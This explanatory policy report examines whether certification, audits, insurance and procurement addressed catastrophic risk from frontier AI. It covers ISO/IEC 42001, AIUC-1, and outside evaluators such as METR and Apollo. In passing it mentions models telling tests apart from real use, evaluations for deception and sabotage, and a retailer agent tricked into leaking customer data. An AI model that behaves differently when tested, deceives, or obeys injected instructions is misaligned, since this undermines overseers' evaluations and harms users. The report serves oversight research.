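# Whether market-driven assurance reached catastrophic risk from frontier AI, 2024–2026

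## What market-driven assurance is and what counts as reaching catastrophic risk

Companies that sell or use artificial intelligence often have to persuade customers, insurers or investors that a system is safe enough to buy, insure or invest in. In market-driven assurance, an outside party examines the system, or the organization behind it, because these groups want the check and not because a law requires it. Other industries have long used this kind of assurance. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and legislators still draw on its private model codes, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

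Such a check can apply to a frontier developer or a deployer. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the most capable general-purpose models. A deployer builds a product on one of those models or uses one in its business, such as a bank whose chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. The distinction matters because the most serious dangers start with what the developer's model can do, while much of the buying and insuring involves deployers.

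Why would anyone pay for a check that no law requires? Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, answer with a standard formula from finance:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value of a project, E(X) is the average return a firm expects from it, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns around that average, and λ is the firm's dislike of uncertainty. In an invented example, a deployer expects $10 million, with a spread of $4 million and a λ of 0.5, so the project is worth $8 million to it (10 − 0.5 × 4). An audit that halves the spread raises the value to $9 million, so the deployer should pay up to $1 million for it. λ falls in a boom, and at 0.1 the same audit is worth only $200,000. Tomei and his co-authors also point out that E(X) counts private returns, so it leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone deliberately includes it. They do not claim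 that markets alone can protect society.

### The four channels

One channel is certification, in which a company pays a private certification body to audit it against a published standard, and customers rely on the certificate. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organization manages its AI risks. Another, AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is linked to insurance. Private firms, not ISO itself, carry out the audits for ISO standards, as Anda Bologa explains in an article for CEPA, a policy research centre.

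An audit can go deeper because the auditor is not limited to a fixed standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require secure access to information that is not public. Philanthropists and developers pay for most outside assessment today, and an assessor who depends on a developer's money may be tempted to approve whatever it is shown. Users, investors, insurers and policymakers rely on the findings. According to the paper, audits in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels for grading how much confidence an audit deserves.

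In insurance, the policyholder pays a premium and the insurer checks the risk, usually by asking questions before it agrees to a policy. The insurer relies on its own assessment, because it loses money if it misjudges the client. Business customers also rely on the policy, and routinely turn away suppliers who cannot prove that they are insured. An insurer can therefore push a client towards safer conduct by raising the premium, attaching conditions or refusing cover. CSIS notes that insurers cannot see which AI models their clients run or whether the controls the clients describe exist, which weakens this influence.

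In procurement, the buyer writes safety conditions into a purchase, the supplier bears the cost of meeting them, and the buyer or an assessor it trusts checks that they are met before the buyer signs. Tomei and colleagues give the example of the United States military, whose annual budget of $916 billion lets it impose rules that foreign suppliers also follow. A government that buys software this way acts as a customer, even though it can also make laws.

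These channels influence one another. A buyer may accept a certificate in place of its own inspection, and an insurer may offer better terms for an audited system, so one shallow check can affect many decisions. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a deployer is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying frontier model. Investors also rely on these checks. Tomei and colleagues treat investors' own inquiries as a separate mechanism, while Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law and policy, discuss investor pressure alongside insurance and procurement as a way to spread auditing.

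### Three catastrophic risks and one legal threshold

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to carry out severe harm or substantially help with it, whether or not anyone uses that ability. Biological weapons work and major cyberattacks are the usual examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

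Mass-casualty misuse occurs when someone gets past those safeguards and uses the model to kill or injure many people. A developer can lower this risk without removing the capability, for instance by blocking certain requests, so checking the safeguards serves a different purpose from checking the capability.

Loss of control, which can occur without any human intending harm, means that an AI system acts against its developer's intent in ways the developer cannot reliably stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a narrower definition from the international report, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The narrower definition suits emergency planning, but the broader one is more useful for judging assurance because a check should catch the problem while the system is still easy to stop.

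California has put numbers on catastrophe. Its Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, then limits the incidents that count. The model must have done one of these things:

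- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Size alone is not enough. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement exceeded the dollar threshold, but a copyright dispute is none of the three. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage, and harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form is also excluded. The casualty figure is a convention. California Assembly analyses give it as more than 100 people in an earlier draft and later as 50, the figure that became law. The choice of subject matter looks less arbitrary, because European experts arrived at a similar list. Under the European Union's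 code of practice for the most capable models, according to the Georgetown research centre CSET, developers must always assess weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capability and harmful manipulation.

Most AI failures are ordinary rather than catastrophic. A chatbot gives a wrong answer, a system leaks personal data, or a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants because of their sex or race. The losses can be small or large. A chatbot's false statement cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while a deepfake of its executives cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Because people have already suffered such failures, complained and sued, auditors know what to look for and insurers have at least some claims to study. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also distinguishes misuse and system failures that already do visible harm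 from catastrophic risks whose triggers remain poorly understood.

Some types of failure include both ordinary and catastrophic risks. An auditor's plan would cover theft under "information security" whether the thief copied customer records, which is an ordinary data breach, or the model itself, which may give the thief a dangerous capability without its safeguards.

### Market demand, voluntary pledge and legal duty

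A frontier developer may test a model for biological risk because the market demands it, because the developer promised to, or because a law requires it. The quickest way to tell these motives apart is to ask what the company would lose by refusing. If it would lose a sale, an insurance policy or an investment, the motive is market demand. Breaking a voluntary pledge would harm its reputation and perhaps nothing else, while breaking a legal duty would mean facing a regulator or a court.

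Frontier developers mostly relied on pledges. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and describe most risk management as still voluntary. In California, SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. The law makes the framework's promises enforceable, though the developer still decides much of what to promise. For example, the framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit.

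Europe's code of practice causes the opposite confusion. Signing it is voluntary, but the code is a tool for complying with obligations under the AI Act, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* by the chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet those obligations. Evaluations that signatories commission under the code are therefore poor evidence of what customers or insurers want.

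Market demand became more important because governments were doing less than many people had expected. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and the federal government has favoured light regulation since. The European Union kept its AI Act but postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, while Britain left AI to its existing regulators. California's law was an exception to this retreat. Even so, public checking was limited. Across 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found governments better prepared in their institutions than in evaluation, verification or accountability. Commercial checks were spreading over the same period. Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and in June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI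 cover to seven product lines. CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of American AI deployment. That may well be right, but ordinary failures happen in deployment, and the claim leaves open whether insurers had any influence on the development of frontier models.

### Five questions

Five questions can settle how far a given certificate, audit, policy or purchasing rule got.

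1. Does the instrument name the catastrophic risk? A broad heading does not settle this. In the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, "intentional misuse" runs from fraud to nuclear weapons, and "unintended system behavior" takes in both a deleted file and loss of control.
2. Does anyone test for it? Reading the company's policy is not a test. Somebody has to try the model on the dangerous task, or try to break the safeguard. Even then a good result can mislead, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.
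3. Does the check reach the developer's own models, including those used only internally? A model can do harm before any customer sees it, and outside assessors typically have no view of the systems a developer runs for itself.
4. Does a price, certificate or sale depend on the result? If the insurer charges the same premium whatever the tester finds, the test has no commercial force.
5. Did the developer change anything because of it? This is the hardest to establish, since developers change their models all the time and seldom explain why. It does happen: government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems that developers fixed before release.

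An instrument fully reaches catastrophic risk only if every answer is yes. Partial answers are still informative, but they don't meet that standard. For example, an insurer can name a catastrophic event in a policy solely to exclude it from coverage.

An online retailer might put a customer-service agent built on a frontier developer's model on its website. In an ordinary failure, a visitor types a message that looks like an instruction from the retailer's staff, and the agent hands over another customer's address and order history.

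The retailer's cyber policy may well name this risk, since insurers still offer cyber cover for privacy and security breaches involving AI. But a leaked address does not count as catastrophic risk here, because it involves neither a dangerous capability nor a loss of control, and it will not kill 50 people. An assessor can easily test for leaks by sending the agent hundreds of deceptive messages in an afternoon and counting them, but the results will not show whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen. The assessor also does not need access to the developer's laboratory, because the failure occurred in the retailer's agent, with its particular instructions and its access to the order database. The assessment therefore does not cover models that the developer keeps for internal use.

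The result does have financial consequences. A business customer could refuse to buy the agent until the leaks stop, and the insurer could raise the premium or decline to renew. The retailer will probably respond by cutting the agent's access to customer records. The frontier developer has much less reason to act. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so the retailer would bear most of the loss from a serious leak.

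## Certification: what ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates attest

Before buying its customer-service agent, the online retailer could have asked the supplier for a certificate. By 2026, suppliers could offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how a company manages AI, or an AIUC-1 certificate, which covers a particular AI agent (a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own actions). AIUC-1 is the more obvious place to look for a commercial check on catastrophic risk, because it has a requirement on catastrophic misuse and ISO/IEC 42001 does not.

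### From scope to yearly audit

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so a certificate attests to how an organization runs its processes, not how a product performs. The older standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) work the same way.

Under clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, a company first sets the scope of its management system by choosing which units, activities and AI systems to include. A developer may include everything it does, or only the product it sells to businesses. Auditors do not examine anything outside that scope, so a buyer has to read the scope on the certificate before drawing any conclusion from it.

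The company then assesses its risks under Clause 6, which requires it to write criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk and to follow a procedure that would give comparable results when repeated. For each risk, the company estimates the consequences for itself, individuals and society, and the likelihood where it can. It must also carry out an impact assessment of how the deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse of its systems could affect people and society. Companies usually keep the results in a risk register, a running list of each risk's rating, owner and response.

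Controls are the measures the company takes against those risks. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them, including documenting how the company verifies and validates a system, keeping logs of the system's operation, and planning how to tell users about incidents. None deals specifically with weapons or loss of control. The company decides which controls its risks call for, checks its choice against the annex, and writes a statement of applicability that gives a reason for including or leaving out each control. Management must also approve whatever risk remains.

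An outside certification body then audits the company in two stages. The auditors first read the documents to see whether the company is ready. They return to interview staff and sample records for evidence that people follow the written procedures. The company has to correct any major failure they find before it receives the certificate. A certificate lasts three years. Under ISO's general rules for certifiers, the auditors come back at least once a year for a shorter check and carry out a full audit before renewal. That is slow for frontier AI, where a developer can release several models between two visits.

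At every stage, the auditors certify the management system. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a comparison led by researchers at Oxford, explains that management system standards govern how an organization runs its processes as a whole, and that risk management is only one component. A developer can therefore keep its certificate even if its model does badly on a safety test. Suppose that a developer's procedure requires a test for dangerous capabilities before each release, followed by a decision from a named executive. The test results are alarming, the executive accepts the risk, and the company files both documents. The auditor has nothing to report because staff followed the procedure, but would have found a failure if they had skipped the test, even if the model was harmless.

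### A risk register without biological misuse

Two hypothetical frontier developers, Alder and Birch, illustrate how much freedom this leaves a company over the risks it considers. Their models are equally capable.

Alder's risk register includes the risk that a novice uses the model to make a pathogen. Alder rates the consequences as extreme and the likelihood as low. It blocks the relevant requests, hires biologists to try to get past the block before each release, and has its chief executive approve the remaining risk. Birch's register covers biased answers, leaked personal data, copyright claims and service outages, but has no entry on biology.

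Alder should pass the audit easily because it has recorded the consequences, likelihood, controls and approval, and an auditor can trace each of them. The auditor will ask how Alder arrived at "low" but will not repeat the biologists' work, so Alder would receive the same certificate even if its block were easy to bypass.

Birch's certification depends on two clauses. Clause 6.1.2 requires a company to have a procedure for identifying risks that affect its AI objectives, which the company chooses itself. The standard does not list risks that every company must consider. An advisory annex suggests objectives such as fairness, privacy, safety and security, and names sources of risk such as the level of automation, but does not mention biological weapons. If Birch applied its procedure consistently, it satisfies this clause.

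Clause 6.1.4 is harder for Birch to satisfy, because the impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse and its consequences for society. An auditor who knew that other developers had added safeguards against biological misuse could call it foreseeable and ask why Birch left it out. Birch might answer that it had considered this misuse and found its model no more useful than a textbook. A written assessment saying so would probably be enough, since the auditor's task is to check that Birch made the assessment, and few auditors of management systems could judge the biology.

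Under the standard's text, both companies could obtain a certificate, although Birch could face an awkward audit if its auditor is well informed. A customer comparing the certificates would see no difference between the companies unless they also shared their registers. Ziosi and colleagues observe that ISO's risk management standards likewise set out procedures for finding risks but do not specify the risks themselves.

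### Anthropic's certificate

On 13 January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and described itself as one of the first frontier laboratories to hold one. Schellman, an American audit firm accredited and overseen by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate.

According to the announcement, the certificate is for "our AI management system". The announcement does not list the models, teams or sites that the system covers, and it refers readers to the company's online Trust Center for the certificate itself.

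Anthropic said its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gave independent validation of "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". A management-system audit can support most of that claim, but hardly the word "comprehensive", because the standard has no list of risks against which an auditor could measure completeness. Anthropic also listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's elements. Schellman could confirm that Anthropic had a testing procedure and followed it, but certifying a management system does not establish whether Claude, Anthropic's model, behaved as intended.

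Anthropic did not claim that Schellman had tested any model for dangerous capabilities. Its announcement describes the certificate as building on the company's existing Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its precautions against catastrophic risk. In principle, a developer could include such a policy in the scope of its management system, and the auditor would then check each year that staff had carried out the evaluations the policy promised. The announcement does not say that Anthropic did this.

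OpenAI and several cloud businesses also hold certificates. Scope matters particularly for the cloud businesses. Google Cloud sells access to the Gemini models, but Google DeepMind trains them, so a certificate for Google Cloud need not cover any decision about training. A certificate also does not rule out serious failures, and certified developers had several in 2026.

### Safety frameworks against risk-management standards

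Frontier developers write their own documents, called frontier safety frameworks, to name the catastrophic risks that ISO's standards leave open. Each framework, such as Anthropic's policy, names a few grave risks and sets thresholds, usually levels of capability at which the developer must test further or add safeguards. In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues asked how these frameworks compare with the established standards and what could be added to each from the other.

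One study compared the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. Where useful, it also drew on a guide to safety in standards (ISO/IEC Guide 51) and the risk management standard for medical devices (ISO 14971). The comparison follows the usual order of risk management: who is responsible, what counts as too much risk, and how the company finds risks, analyses them, decides what to do about them and reduces them. The study largely left out ISO/IEC 42001 to keep the analysis focused, so its findings apply to that standard only by analogy. It compared only documents, so it does not show how well any company follows its own framework.

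The frameworks are weakest at defining how much risk their thresholds represent. In aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The AI frameworks mostly describe a catastrophic scenario in words and specify what a model would have to be able to do, but seldom how likely or severe the harm would then be. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a framework's thresholds for biological weapons and for automated AI research represent similar amounts of risk. Developers also rarely explain how they chose their thresholds. Anthropic, among the most explicit, modelled its safety levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms.

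The developers rely heavily on model evaluations, but their frameworks have a similar gap after testing. The frameworks do not make clear how a test score becomes an estimate of real-world risk, or how the developers combine results from several methods. Most of the frameworks begin with a fixed list of risks. Unlike Birch's procedure, starting from a list guarantees attention to biology and cyberattacks, but it gives a developer less help in noticing a danger missing from the list. Meta's framework does more than most to address this, because it provides for workshops with outside experts and for scenarios of how different attackers might use a model.

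ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address reporting serious incidents, which some of the frameworks do. They rarely provide for outside testing, and they lack the staged approach that Microsoft and Anthropic use, in which early signs of a dangerous capability trigger a deeper investigation. Under the standards, a company begins from the intended purpose of its system, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and frontier models change substantially in that time.

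The group recommends that the next standard for frontier AI tie each threshold to severity and likelihood and require developers to justify it. The standard would also specify when developers must bring in outside experts and how far to involve them. Developers would decide in advance how they may respond to a bad result, including by strengthening safeguards, withholding the model or stopping development, and would evaluate the risk both before and after applying safeguards. They would also have to show how their procedure reliably finds known risks. That requirement would have mattered to Birch, because a register with no entry on biology would be hard to defend under it. These are still proposals, and no company can obtain a certificate against them.

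### What AIUC-1 requires on catastrophic misuse

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 explicitly mentions catastrophic risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched the standard in 2025 for companies that sell AI agents. It promotes AIUC-1 as an equivalent of SOC 2 for AI agents. SOC 2 is the report on general controls that software suppliers show to business customers.

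The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. AIUC attached the text to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. The society domain has two requirements. F001 covers the use of AI for cyberattacks and exploitation, and F002 covers catastrophic misuse, which the standard describes as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Both require the company to "implement or document guardrails". *What is AIUC-1*, by the consultancy CompliancePoint, repeats this phrase.

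F001 and F002 both appear to be mandatory. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026), an article from a company that sells compliance software, lists them as mandatory. AIUC's submission to the Board describes several other requirements as optional, including those on quality management and on flagging risky outputs for human review, but not F001 or F002. AIUC keeps the official designations in its online registry.

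A company can meet a mandatory requirement by doing little. AIUC-1 divides the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and optional "mays". AIUC describes one "may", human approval of an agent's sensitive actions, as a supplemental control that a company can select. The only "should" in F002 is the model developer's results from its own tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and of the safeguards against them. Watching the agent's conversations for signs of weapons development is a "may". Similarly, the "should" in F001 is the developer's results on offensive cyber capabilities, and blocking requests for malicious code is a "may".

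Under this wording, a company can meet both requirements by documenting its model provider's safeguards. Aguardic calls the job of collecting and maintaining the safety evaluations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish "manual but straightforward". In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains, because documentation alone can satisfy controls there.

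The retailer's supplier, for example, could download the report that the developer published with its model and file the pages on biological weapons, without anyone asking the agent about pathogens. The text of F002 also sets no pass mark, so a report of worrying capabilities and strong safeguards would meet it as well as a report of no capability.

For ordinary failures AIUC-1 is much more demanding:

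| Requirement | Main evidence | Recurring test of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack (B001) | Records of attempts to manipulate the agent, and the fixes | At least every three months |
| Harmful outputs (C010) | Results from outside assessors, and the fixes | At least every three months |
| Invented facts (D002) | Results from outside assessors, and the fixes | At least every three months |
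| Unauthorized actions through other software (D004) | Results from outside assessors, and the fixes | At least every three months |
| Cyber misuse (F001) | The model developer's own test results | None specified |
| Catastrophic misuse (F002) | The model developer's own test results | None specified |

The standard's examples of "harmful outputs" are distressed or angry replies, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception, but not instructions for a weapon. The benchmark the standard suggests, ToxiGen, measures hateful language about minority groups. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, lists security, safety and reliability as the domains where a company cannot rely on documents alone, and omits the society domain.

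A company could choose to bring catastrophic misuse into the quarterly tests. Requirement C012 calls for outside testing of any further high-risk outputs that the company has listed in its own catalogue of risks. If the company listed help with biological weapons, assessors would have to test the agent for it every three months. But the company decides what to list, based on what its agent can do and where customers use it, and a company selling a shopping assistant has little reason to include that risk. The same discretion allowed Birch to leave biology out of its register.

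AIUC has itself given reasons to doubt the evidence that F002 accepts. In its submission to the Board, AIUC argues that a provider's certificates and system cards "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a customer has configured and controlled a particular use properly, and it recommends evaluating the agent in the setting where it will run. By that argument, a developer's report cannot establish that the supplier's agent will refuse to help with a weapon, because the supplier may have changed the instructions, filters or tools. Such changes are common enough that AIUC wants banks to reassess a system after them.

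There is still a reasonable case for F002. The developer has the specialists and access needed to measure a dangerous capability in its model. It would be wasteful, and possibly hazardous, for hundreds of small suppliers to commission their own tests of whether a model helps users with pathogens. The requirement may also influence which models suppliers buy, because a supplier will struggle to produce the evidence if the model's developer has published no such tests. If enough customers insist on AIUC-1, developers will have a commercial reason to run the tests and publish the results.

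That defence relies on the developer's results being sound, and AIUC-1 does not check them. Under requirement E006, a company must investigate its model provider, but only on data handling, personal information, security and legal compliance. The certificate therefore relies on what the developer reported about its own model, which falls short of the independent audit of the underlying model that Brundage and colleagues consider necessary.

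### AIUC's several roles

An AIUC-1 certification typically takes four to eight weeks. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), AIUC staff first compare the company's policies and safeguards with the standard, help the company fix what is missing, and then run technical tests on the agent. An outside auditor reviews the evidence, and AIUC issues the certificate. Joe Sigman has an interest in the standard's success because he works for Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor and the certifier of Anthropic's management system. AIUC describes the same division of labour in its submission.

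AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser reports that the security commentator Zack Korman has argued that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. A company that profits from certificates has a reason to write requirements its clients can meet and to test those clients leniently. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies charged the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. He adds that clients choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business.

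Some of this also applies to ISO/IEC 42001, because the company selects and pays the certifier. But the safeguards are stronger, since the auditing firms are separate from ISO, answer to an accreditation board, and under ISO's rules may not consult on a management system they will certify. AIUC, by contrast, helps clients close their gaps and then tests the result.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to certify strictly. If AIUC certifies a bad agent and then insures it, AIUC loses money when the agent fails, whereas a credit rating agency did not have to cover the losses on a bond it had overrated. How much this difference matters depends on the share of the loss that AIUC itself bears, and on whether claims arrive soon enough to correct its judgment. Claims over invented refund policies or leaked records probably would, because an agent that makes such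 mistakes will make them often, and AIUC would see the cost within a year or two.

The incentive is far weaker for catastrophic misuse. An insurer pays no more than the limit of its policy, however many people an incident harms. The event may also never occur while the policy is in force, so AIUC could approve thin evidence under F002 for years without paying a claim. The insurance therefore gives AIUC good reason to test for hallucinations every quarter and much less reason to test for help with weapons. The standard distributes its tests the same way, which suggests but does not prove that money explains the difference. Tests for weapons-related help are also harder to run and require specialists that few testing firms employ.

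AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Board and said that certificates should never substitute for the judgment of a bank or its supervisor. It also warned that reliance on a small number of assurance providers could become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning applies to its own market, where AIUC runs the technical tests behind every certificate. Aguardic names Anthropic among the technical contributors to AIUC-1, alongside Cisco, MITRE and Stanford. This means that a developer whose own test reports can satisfy F002 helped to build the standard, though it does not show that Anthropic had any part in drafting that requirement.

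### Records for a stricter check

Certification is more useful as preparation for a more demanding examination. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 should have a dated risk register, a written reason for every control it rejected, the name of the manager who approved the remaining risk, and internal audit reports. AIUC-1 adds logs of what the agent did, records of who approved model changes, and quarterly test results with the fixes that followed. Without these records, an outside examiner has to reconstruct past decisions from interviews and old messages, and may never learn who made them.

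An examiner of dangerous capabilities could start with Alder's register, see the "low" rating, ask for the biologists' results and try to reproduce them. Birch's file would also be useful, because the missing entry is a finding. If Birch recorded why it considered biological misuse implausible, the examiner could test that reason against the model. A court or regulator could read the same page after an accident.

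Ziosi and colleagues found that several safety frameworks from frontier developers send risk decisions to senior managers for review, but rarely explain what information those managers see or how they compare it with the thresholds. ISO's risk-management standards require a company to document such decisions, communicate them and validate them at the right level. The researchers therefore think it is promising to combine the standards' rigour with the frameworks' specific thresholds.

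No one has yet shown that certified developers accept tougher audits, and a company could just as easily treat the certificate as a reason to refuse them. The records also cover only what is in the certificate's scope, so a developer that certified only its business product would have no such records for a model it used internally. For agents, at least, the standard could improve quickly. Zeltser expects a new certification to settle over several cycles, as buyers learn what to ask. AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, and could add an outside test to F002 years before ISO's five-yearly review produced anything comparable in ISO/IEC 42001.

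## Outside audits and evaluations of frontier developers

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AIUC-1 requires a company to have outsiders test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, unless the company lists that risk. Specialist organizations tested frontier models for such dangers anyway in 2025 and 2026, often in the last days before a release. Most of their work was evaluation, which measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. An audit also checks whether the company's claims are true and whether its staff follow its policies.

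Alder, the invented developer with biological misuse in its risk register, could undergo both an evaluation and an audit. An evaluator would give Alder's model laboratory problems and score its answers. An auditor would ask whether Alder's chief executive saw those scores before approving the release, whether customers now use the version that the evaluator tested, and whether Alder is running a stronger model that no outsider has seen. The scores could look reassuring even if the auditor found problems on all three points.

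A clean evaluation is also weaker evidence than a bad one because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the harm a system could do. A more skilled tester might have found something worse. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the specific test setting. Mallen still considers some findings strong, including the evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue some distant goal of their own.

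### What evaluators saw and who paid them

METR, a nonprofit with a few dozen staff, studies how much a model can do without human help. By the end of 2025 it had reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, using Anthropic's test results, deployment information and description of its safeguards. For its analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also used private statements from OpenAI about the company's expectations and plans, so it could estimate the risk from models that did not yet exist. Both reviews went beyond testing one model, though METR had to take much of what the companies told it on trust.

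Apollo Research, which had 15 to 20 staff, mainly tests whether models deceive people. Brundage and colleagues describe the most access that METR and Apollo had received from developers by December 2025. The two groups could query models through an API and read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They were also given versions trained not to refuse requests, a few internal documents, private assurances on specific points and one staff interview. Outside evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or a model's internal workings.

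Even access through the API was unreliable. Developers sometimes updated a model in the middle of an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results, or substituted a weaker version without notice when their servers were overloaded. Many would not promise to keep an evaluator's questions out of future training, so a later model might do well because it had already seen them.

METR says it takes no payment from developers beyond free use of their products. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors, committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND. According to RAND (2024), the money was to pay for new testing methods and for evaluations of each new generation of frontier models before deployment. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.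 So although METR refuses fees, it still depends on developers for access to their next models.

The UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in public funding and more than 100 technical staff. It and its smaller American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models before release. In a few pilots, developers gave government testers internal documentation and the models' written reasoning. The British institute and Anthropic also tried secure hardware that lets a tester run an evaluation without either side revealing its secrets to the other, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

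Commercial testers often worked on narrower questions. Gray Swan and Haize Labs, for example, tested how well safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. The American government chose Scale AI as the first independent evaluator for CAISI's predecessor. According to Scale AI's announcement, *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers of any size could volunteer for the company's tests and decide whether to share the results with the government. The subjects the announcement lists are mathematics, reasoning and coding, none of which is a dangerous capability in itself.

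### Little time and no veto

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to evaluate Astra before its public release in September 2026. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four days. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days under AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

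No evaluator could delay a release on its own authority. Developers took part voluntarily, had more bargaining power over the contract, and decided how to respond to the findings. An evaluator who objected could publish its concerns if the contract allowed, but risked losing access to the next model. Findings sometimes led to changes, as when developers fixed problems that the British and American institutes had found. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour unless other tools accompany the tests, drawing on the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation.

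Most of the demand for these tests came from developers' own pledges and from governments. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers committed to supporting outside evaluation. According to Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), the European Union's code of practice requires independent assessment in some situations. Commercial pressure also had some influence. Brundage and colleagues list competition, reputation and the law among the reasons most leading developers test their models. A developer that wants to sell to banks may also be glad to name a respected evaluator in its release report.

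Customers and insurers probably had little influence on outside testing, judging by how uneven participation was. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside test of a Chinese model before release. If customers or insurers had insisted on such tests, developers competing for the same customers would probably have obtained them more consistently. Refusing a test was more clearly a risk to a developer's standing with governments and researchers than to its sales.

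### Four levels of confidence

In January 2026 Brundage and 47 co-authors described a fuller examination, the frontier audit, which combines evaluation with verification of the developer's claims. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an auditor could report with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Main access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
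|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; written reasoning; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Samples of training logs and computing records; versions without safeguards; internal safety documents; interviews across several teams | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
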